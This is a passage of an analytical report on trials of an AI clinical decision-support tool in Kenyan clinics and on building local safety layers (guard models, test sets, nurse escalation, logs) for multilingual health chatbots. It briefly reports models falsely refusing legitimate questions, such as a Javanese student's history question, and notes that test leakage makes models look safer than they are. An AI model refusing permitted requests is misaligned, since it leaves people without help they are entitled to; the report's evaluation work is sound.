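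*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers at 15 of its clinics. A panel of 108 doctors used the records to rate a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions the paper reports for the main study period.

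| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even with the tool, the doctors found a treatment error in about half of the visits. Those rates are uncertain, because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only a little more often than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the doctors and supplied several of its authors.

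The effect on patients was unclear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for the follow-up. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

Penda's staff found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In another case, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

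### What the local fitting consisted of

Penda's staff adapted the model by writing instructions, without retraining it. The instructions described the diseases common in Kenya, summarised national guidelines and Penda's own rules, and gave examples of what should trigger each colour of alert. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert. The staff were more lenient about incomplete histories, because early versions had interrupted the officers too often. They also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do.

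Much of the work concerned timing. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The check now runs whenever an officer finishes a section of the record. When many officers used it at once, the answers arrived too late to help, so engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

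The officers still had to act on the alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then chose an enthusiastic officer in each clinic to coach the others, and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

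Some officers asked for advice that followed Kenyan guidelines more closely, including those on meningitis and heart attacks, and took account of which medicines were available locally.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested an almost identical tool for its effect on patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient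 was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result is compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. For every 1,000 patients, the tool may have done anything from preventing 13 failures to causing one. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

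The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool before and learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

As in the first study, the records improved. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as good when officers had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to the correct use of antibiotics for fever, to malaria prescriptions, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. The model cost about 4 cents per patient and antibiotic spending fell by 15 cents per patient, but the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and running the software.

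The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts:

- They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%.
- The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.
- The reviewers considered the officer's decision justified in only 28% of cases.

Good advice could make a large difference to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the tool with stopping her from sending the child home; a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Clinicians can also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier review of AI Consult, found that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates, and called for local guardrails. In 118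 visits (8.0%), a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely absent from the final version.

### Feedback without local fitting

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria feedback from a language model. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a presentation of the project, that the team wanted to know whether a model could help "out of the box". Few clinics could spend months adjusting a tool, and one that worked without adjustment would be easier to spread to places with no medical records or training data.

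The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients. Academic doctors who read some of the notes, without knowing which ones the model had influenced, preferred the plans made with its help. But Abaluck and colleagues report that doctors working at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

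This disagreement between remote reviewers and on-site doctors weakens the evidence from Nairobi, because the doctors who assessed Penda's error rates saw only the records. A model that prompts an officer to write down more symptoms will make the record look better even if the patient gets the same care.

None of these trials compared languages, but *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) did, in a test based on 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. The models' answers scored higher than clinicians' on every measure, and the models' results were only slightly worse when they answered in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. This is encouraging for transfer, but the test graded answers to questions and did not follow patients.

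### The model, the clinicians or the workflow

Penda's tool looks safer than ChatGPT, but the figures for the two measure different things. Doctors in Nairobi judged single red alerts from Penda's tool and found only 4% unsafe or inappropriate. For ChatGPT, a model scored the worst answer in each conversation, which gave GPT-5 a high-risk rate of 19–24%. A better model does not explain the gap, because Penda used GPT-4o, which also answered many of the ChatGPT users' questions and had a high-risk rate close to GPT-5's.

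GPT-4o's task at Penda was also easier than answering the public through ChatGPT. A clinical officer talked to the patient and wrote up the history, vital signs and examination findings, so the model did not have to interpret the patient's own words. It then checked the officer's plan. ChatGPT receives only what the user thinks to mention. A clinical officer can also dismiss a bad alert, while a worried parent at home may act on a bad answer.

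The best evidence that workflow matters comes from the first Penda study, which used the same model throughout. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month and 12.7% lower after Penda had sped it up and begun coaching. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much the coaching contributed. An older version of the tool, which officers had to open themselves, reached only about 60% of visits.

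The officers' decisions probably also limited the benefit. In the randomised trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, though most of the advice was sound. Some of it may have been impractical for patients who could not afford another test.

Local fitting may not explain the difference between the Nairobi and Nigerian results. People who read the notes saw an improvement in both places, but only the Nigerian study also reported what doctors on site observed. Penda's tool in Nairobi might have looked no better if doctors on site had assessed it too.

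Penda is also unusually capable. It has used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of simple reminders, along with other quality work, had raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that less well-equipped clinics might benefit more because they have more errors to prevent. Toyama's amplification thesis implies that they would benefit less, because someone has to act on the alerts.

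An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Some officers would get the model with generic instructions and others would get Penda's version, and half of each group would also receive coaching. Doctors on site would examine the same patients and count the officers' errors. A trial that counted deaths and hospital stays instead would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

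## What a locally adaptable safety layer would require

Penda Health seemed to get better results from the same model after its staff sped up the alerts and coached the officers. Few small organisations could do as much, but many could run a safety layer, a set of safeguards around a model that local staff can change without retraining the model. The successes and failures of earlier services suggest that such a layer needs seven parts. Teams have tried most of them separately, but nobody appears to have tested all seven together.

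| Part | Tried in a working service | Still a proposal or a laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Written local policy | Guidelines for the models that review answers in FarmerChat and Shiksha Copilot | Rules that users and local groups help to write |
| Detector that reads the policy | The same reviewing models, with no reported catch rates | Policy-reading guards in African languages, tested only on benchmarks |
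| Native speakers' test set, rerun at every model change | FarmerChat's tests of new speech models and Aravind's quarterly checks of its eye screening | A safety test before every change of a chatbot's model |
| Escalation with enough staff | PROMPTS's help desk, and ASHABot's supervisors, who seldom answered | A detector set to match the staff available |
| Logs and incident reports | ASHABot's logs, which exposed gaps in its documents | Incident reports that organisations share |
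| Budget for upkeep | Grants and credits that run out | Money for evaluation in every deployment grant |
| Operation on weak connections | Text messages, and ReadAI's software on the assessor's own device | A complete safety layer that works offline |

### Policy, detector and test set

A model can be fluent in Hindi and still not apply India's ban on revealing the sex of a fetus, so somebody has to write such rules down. Two pages might be enough for a maternal-health service. The rules would list what the chatbot must never do, such as name a dose, and what it must pass to a nurse, such as any mention of bleeding. They would also list questions it must answer even if a generic filter would block them, such as frank ones about contraception.

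Each rule needs a named person who can change it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe their organisation's assessment of a farm-advice platform in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Several organisations supplied its data, models and services, and it was unclear who was responsible for accuracy, updates and harm once the advice reached a farmer. These responsibilities can be assigned in a written policy but not by testing the model.

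If the detector reads the written policy directly, a nurse's edit to it can take effect the same day. Some detectors work better with English rules, so a service might keep an English copy for the software and a local-language copy for its staff, but someone would have to make sure the two match.

A single headline score is a poor basis for choosing a detector. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report on an audit of a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children to predict which ones the state will separate from their families. Its reported accuracy was 0.94, meaning a randomly chosen child who was later separated had a 94% chance of scoring higher than one who was not. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed 27% of the separated children. A deployer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold it will use. BabelGuard's larger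 version, for instance, looks much better on its detection rate than on its false-alarm rate.

Both rates can change whenever the model, the guard or the policy changes. Llama Guard's false alarm rate in Tamil, for example, changed from one version to the next. The service therefore needs its own test set, written by people who know the language and the work, and a rule against switching models without rerunning the tests.

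One precedent is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with Indian community health workers. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health workers contributed details such as the terms people use and how long they like answers to be. The paper also warns that a health test translated from English may leave out Indians' questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

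A small service could start with 100 messages that should trigger an alert or a refusal and 100 harmless ones. If two native speakers read every answer and each needs two minutes per answer, one round takes about 13 hours of work. Repeating the test after each of four model changes a year would take about 53 hours. A system that fails none of 100 independent tries probably has a true failure rate below about 3%. A test of this size would reveal a serious decline in safety but could miss a slight one.

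*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives advice that a clinic could also use. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because either may cause a failure. It also recommends updating the test questions regularly and protecting them from leaks, because a model that has learned from a published test will look safer than it is.

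### How staff time limits the detector

ASHABot's supervisors had little reason to answer the questions forwarded to them, so a safety layer needs staff who are paid to handle escalated messages. The number of staff limits how many messages the detector can usefully flag.

The following example is illustrative. A health text service receives 20,000 messages a day, and a nurse needs three minutes to review each one that the detector flags. If the detector flags 2% of messages, the nurses must review 400 a day, which takes 20 hours. At 6%, they must review 1,200, which takes 60 hours. More generally:

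largest share the detector can flag = (staff-hours × 60) / (messages × minutes per review)

With 30 staff-hours a day, the limit is 1,800/60,000, or 3%.

Suppose 100 of the day's messages are urgent, and the detector has three settings. The service runs every day, and each nurse reviews messages for 30 hours a week.

| Setting | Messages flagged | Urgent messages flagged, out of 100 | Review time per day | Nurses needed |
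|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 (2%) | 70 | 20 hours | 5 |
| Middle | 600 (3%) | 80 | 30 hours | 7 |
| Sensitive | 1,200 (6%) | 95 | 60 hours | 14 |

A service with seven nurses could review only half of the messages flagged at the sensitive setting, even though that setting would look safest in a laboratory test of detection. If the nurses worked in order of arrival, they would reach about 48 urgent messages on the first day, compared with 80 at the middle setting. The backlog at the sensitive setting would also grow by 600 messages a day.

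Sorting the queue by the detector's score would avoid most of that loss. The nurses would start with the 600 highest-scoring messages, the ones the middle setting would have flagged, and so reach the same 80 urgent ones. The other 15 urgent messages would wait among 585 false alarms. The software could send everyone in that part of the queue a fixed reply listing danger signs and a clinic's phone number.

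Faster reviews would also raise the limit. At 90 seconds each, the seven nurses could review all 1,200 messages, though they might miss more problems. Three minutes per review may be too high an estimate, because the numbers reported for PROMPTS imply that its nurses average less than two minutes per question over an eight-hour day.

Daily totals also do not show shortages at particular times or in particular languages. If a quarter of the 600 flagged messages arrive at night, when no nurse is on duty, 150 people wait until morning. If a tenth are in a second language, reviewing them takes only three hours a day, but someone who reads that language must be available on every shift. The service should set its threshold according to what its staff can review during the busiest hours and in the language the fewest of them read, and review that threshold whenever a nurse leaves.

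### Logs, money and weak connections

A log should record the message, the detector's decision, what the reviewer did and how long the user waited, so that it can expose gaps as ASHABot's log did. It should also record the model and policy versions in use, because otherwise staff can't tell whether a run of problems began with an update.

Logs help only if somebody has a plan for responding to the problems they reveal. The team behind the farm-advice platform had checked the platform's answers to prepared questions and arranged human review for sensitive topics. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no structured defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and no AI-specific plan for responding to incidents. A short plan would name who can switch the chatbot off, who contacts the people it gave bad advice and who tells the provider.

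A safety layer needs money for upkeep after its launch grant ends. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI, all of which ran on time-limited resources. One, the language benchmark IrokoBench, combined five short-term grants and credits. None of the access programmes the projects used offered long-term, automatically renewing access.

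In the example above, rerunning the test set takes 53 hours a year, while nurses spend at least 20 hours a day reviewing messages. A grant that paid for software and testing but not for nurses would leave out most of the cost. Cheap repairs to the model's refusals would save the nurses little time, because most people who need a nurse are asking innocent questions.

A weak internet connection can disable any safety check that runs on a distant server. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that the delay and cost of translating messages for an English-language filter are also most burdensome where bandwidth is scarce.

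Every check therefore needs a default for when it fails. If the detector does not respond within a few seconds, the service should hold the question and send a stored message about danger signs, which needs no AI, instead of letting the model answer unchecked. A clinic could also run a small guard, such as the one Azime and colleagues trained, on its own computer after testing it on patients' messages.

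### What local people may change

Some rules should be the same everywhere. Lucas and colleagues distinguish global harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons, from local ones, such as caste slurs. They would apply universal standards only to the global harms and let the affected communities define the local ones. In a clinic's safety layer, local staff could change the rules on medical advice, sexual health, politics and escalation, but nobody at the clinic could switch off the ban on weapons instructions.

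There are also practical reasons to leave this fixed floor to large institutions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tests for chemical and biological weapons can themselves contain dangerous details and may fall under export controls. Testing in each language also requires people who know both the language and the science. A provider can enforce the floor for customers who use its API. A charity that downloads an open-weight model has no provider checking its messages, so it would need a standard guard for the fixed rules alongside the one that applies the charity's own policy.

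Governments can also use local policy to censor speech. Lucas and colleagues cite Freedom House's finding that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile. Both examples concern social media, but a policy-reading guard would make censoring a chatbot easier, because an official could ban a subject by adding one sentence to the policy, without training a new classifier.

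The same freedom can allow discrimination. A clinic's committee might decide that unmarried women should get no answers about contraception, or a majority might decide that insults against a minority are acceptable.

A fixed floor does not prevent the state's ban or the committee's, because it limits only what a local policy may allow, and censorship adds prohibitions. The safety layer therefore also needs a limit on what a local policy may block.

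Lucas and colleagues propose measuring and publishing the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. In one of their examples, a Javanese-speaking student asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and is refused, although the same question in English gets an answer. However, they define a legitimate request as one that a community-defined policy permits. If a government controlled the policy and banned the subject, the refusal would no longer count as false, and the published rate could be zero.

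A better protection would be a short list of questions that every service of a given kind must answer. People outside both the government and the organisation running the service would write the list. For a health service, it might include danger signs in pregnancy, contraception and how to reach a doctor. Testers would ask each question as a married woman and as an unmarried woman, using names from different castes or ethnic groups, then compare the answers. The service would also publish its policy and tell users when a rule had blocked a reply. The list could draw its principles from Segun and colleagues' proposal to base African AI governance on human rights.

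These measures would do more to expose abuse than to prevent it, since a determined government can order a service to comply or close. Central control has the same weakness, because governments also put pressure on large companies. A provider could also refuse the student's question under its own rules, without anyone in Java having had a say in them. Limiting each policy to the purpose of its service would help, because a rule written for a maternal-health line could not then restrict what students learn about history.

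A service needs logs to find the emergencies it missed, but police could use the same logs to identify people who asked about abortion. Lucas and colleagues warn that automated moderation produces information about who discusses which subjects in which languages. To reduce this risk, a service can remove names and delete messages after a fixed period, but the sooner it deletes them, the harder it is to notice a slow decline in safety.

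### Leaving the work to the laboratories

A small organisation could reasonably expect the companies that build the models to do all this. They can fix a fault once and send the fix to every customer, while a thousand clinics would each have to find and fix it themselves. Their safety work has also produced good results, including the leading models' perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live.

Local work is also hard to expand and sustain. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which Digital Watch recorded, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton asked how careful, community-led testing could cover thousands of languages and continue after the first round.

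The laboratories would not cover thousands of languages soon either. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety with some targeted research for low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues propose a near-term plan that covers about 20 languages.

Lucas and colleagues also argue that laboratories start safety work too late. A model first learns from a large body of text, a stage called pre-training, and developers usually add refusals afterwards, in a stage called alignment. Alignment often relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. In the studies Lucas and colleagues cite, reward models were right 63–66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49–50% of the time in low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than chance, and training that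 favours answers at random can't teach a model to be safe.

One proposal is for developers to include examples of local harms and legitimate local discussion in pre-training. A method of this kind, safety context distillation, reportedly reduced harmful output by 78–89%.

The reward-model figures are concerning, but the evidence doesn't justify Lucas and colleagues' description of later alignment as "structurally ineffective". The key figures come mainly from *The Language Barrier*, a 2024 study of older models, and Lucas and colleagues say they need independent replication. They also cite this study for their opening claim about GPT-5, although the study predates GPT-5.

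In those figures, alignment cut the harmful response rate of a Llama 2 model from 77.4% to 35.6% in high-resource languages, a 54% reduction, and from 80.4% to 57.0% in low-resource ones, a 29% reduction. This is a serious inequality, but alignment still had some effect in both groups.

The paper's own experiment tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the guards averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and nearly closed the gap, although the rate of missed harmful messages was still about 6 percentage points higher for six of the communities. Lucas and colleagues emphasise this remaining difference as evidence that the fault lies in pre-training. But the much larger improvement suggests that later training can help a great deal, at least for guard models and within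 one language. The experiment behind the 78–89% figure, on a model called Aya, also added its safety examples during fine-tuning, after pre-training.

A narrower version of Lucas and colleagues' argument fits the other evidence better. Preference training in other languages made Llama models much safer in Polish and Slovenian but did not help a Qwen model in Swahili. Later training may work only if the model already has a grasp of the language that only pre-training can give, and a clinic can't supply that. Lucas and colleagues say their argument would be refuted if, for example, a reward model trained only on high-resource languages judged answers in low-resource languages just as well.

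The laboratories should therefore be the ones to improve a model's knowledge of Swahili and enforce the ban on weapons instructions, but they can't decide which messages a particular clinic should escalate, or employ a nurse to read them.

### Who runs the tests

Governments have begun to test models together, but the institutes involved have very different roles. Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of ten institutes in three published exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. This gave 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise, because the United States did not take part in the third.

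| Role in the exercise | Records |
|---|---|
| Led the exercise or part of it, and ran models | 8 |
| Ran models without leading | 5 |
| Contributed, with no documented model runs | 9 |
| Role not documented | 7 |

All seven undocumented roles come from the first exercise, whose report named only its three leaders. The Kenyan and Canadian institutes are the only ones with no documented model runs in any exercise. Canada is rich, so national income does not fully explain the division. The documents don't show whether either institute wanted to run models, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

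Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, which covered ten languages, its staff graded Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the third, which tested AI agents, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. Kenya helped decide what to test, but there is no record that it could have repeated the test alone.

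This division of work matters for the quality of the results. In the third exercise, automated graders disagreed with people in 15–41% of cases, depending on the grading model, and disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Other institutes were better placed to notice these errors than the ones that controlled the graders. That doesn't prove that the division of work caused the errors, but letting Kenya's staff run and adjust the Swahili grader would be an obvious thing to try.

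Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. The terms of access should be written down and last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and reuse the tests they helped build.

Independent testing does not have to be expensive. Adan and colleagues rated only two of the twelve African projects as highly independent, and one of these, SAfriSenti, had no specific funding. Its South African team used volunteers, university computers and paid cloud services to label more than 115,000 tweets. The project measured how well models recognise sentiment, which is easier than testing medical safety, and its reliance on volunteers limited its size.

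### Who pays for them

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector. The audit count covers many kinds of AI, including face recognition and risk scores, so it doesn't show how many chatbots have gone unexamined. It also leaves out internal tests and some academic work.

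They blame a lack of funded demand more than a lack of skill. Every audit and assessment they describe from their own work took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it.

The funder or client could also decide what became public. In a published audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when patients may deteriorate, the auditors found that it underestimated risk most often for younger women. The institutions that commissioned the audit of the child-welfare system never released it, although its findings were more alarming. Galdon Clavell and Magaard had to withhold the country's name to describe them.

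One proposal is for funders to make independent evaluation a condition of every grant or loan for an AI system, include the evaluation's cost in the deployment budget, and settle the terms of publication in the contract before anyone knows the findings. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated money for AI in development, an estimated $350–600 million a year. None of them is known to make independent evaluation a binding condition.

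The authors' organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They call their own assessments inexpensive but give no prices. A strict rule could burden the smallest projects, which is presumably why they want the requirement to be proportionate to a system's power over people. For a charity with 500 users, the 200-message test might be enough, with an outside speaker of the language reading a sample.

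Free access to models does not settle who will pay to run and evaluate them. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants, usage credits and technical support for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition but worry that many services will depend on one company's model and tests, and will face higher costs when the subsidy ends. They recommend that such partnerships also fund independent evaluation and open tests that work with any model.

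### What the promises have produced

Several recent initiatives promise some of the testing that small deployers cannot do themselves.

| Initiative | What it promised or proposed | Result or due date |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing exercises | Shared methods for testing models | Three published exercises, and no later one that Adan and colleagues could find by October 2026 |
| African safety agenda, 2025 | A continental institute, an annual forum and tests in more than 25 African languages | A national institute in Kenya, which is not the continental one proposed |
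| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Data on real use, and better tests across languages and cultures | Usage data due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027 |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, February 2026 | Five projects within a year | Due by early 2027 |
| Frontier Model Forum brief, July 2026 | Guidance on multilingual testing | Published, but limited to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |

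Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries assessed for an international index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that no African country had a dedicated safety institute. Adan and colleagues now describe one in Kenya, which has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing power of its own.

Progress towards tests in 25 languages is harder to judge. AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard each cover ten African languages, but neither paper came out of the agenda. The AfroBench benchmark covers 64, but it measures general ability, not safety.

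Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI are among the companies that signed the New Delhi commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives a deadline for the usage data but none for the language tests.

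The commitments are voluntary, and Bhatia and colleagues fear they could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to test the models and companies to publish detailed results regularly. A company could claim to have improved multilingual testing by adding French and Japanese, but a clinic in Kano would still learn nothing about the model's safety in Hausa. The commitment would be easier to verify if each company listed the languages it had tested and reported the rates of harmful answers and false refusals for each.

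The Global South network's five projects cover multilingual tests, gender-related harms, evaluation methods, health information systems and guidelines for buying AI. At its launch, the network had partners and plans but no results. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, one of the founding partners, warned that several similar networks were starting at the same time and needed to coordinate.

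The buying guidelines could make the biggest difference to small deployers. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A single clinic has little power to impose one, but a health ministry buying a chatbot for 500 clinics could refuse to pay until the supplier provided test results in each language those clinics use, the false-alarm rate, and the number of nurses the service would need.
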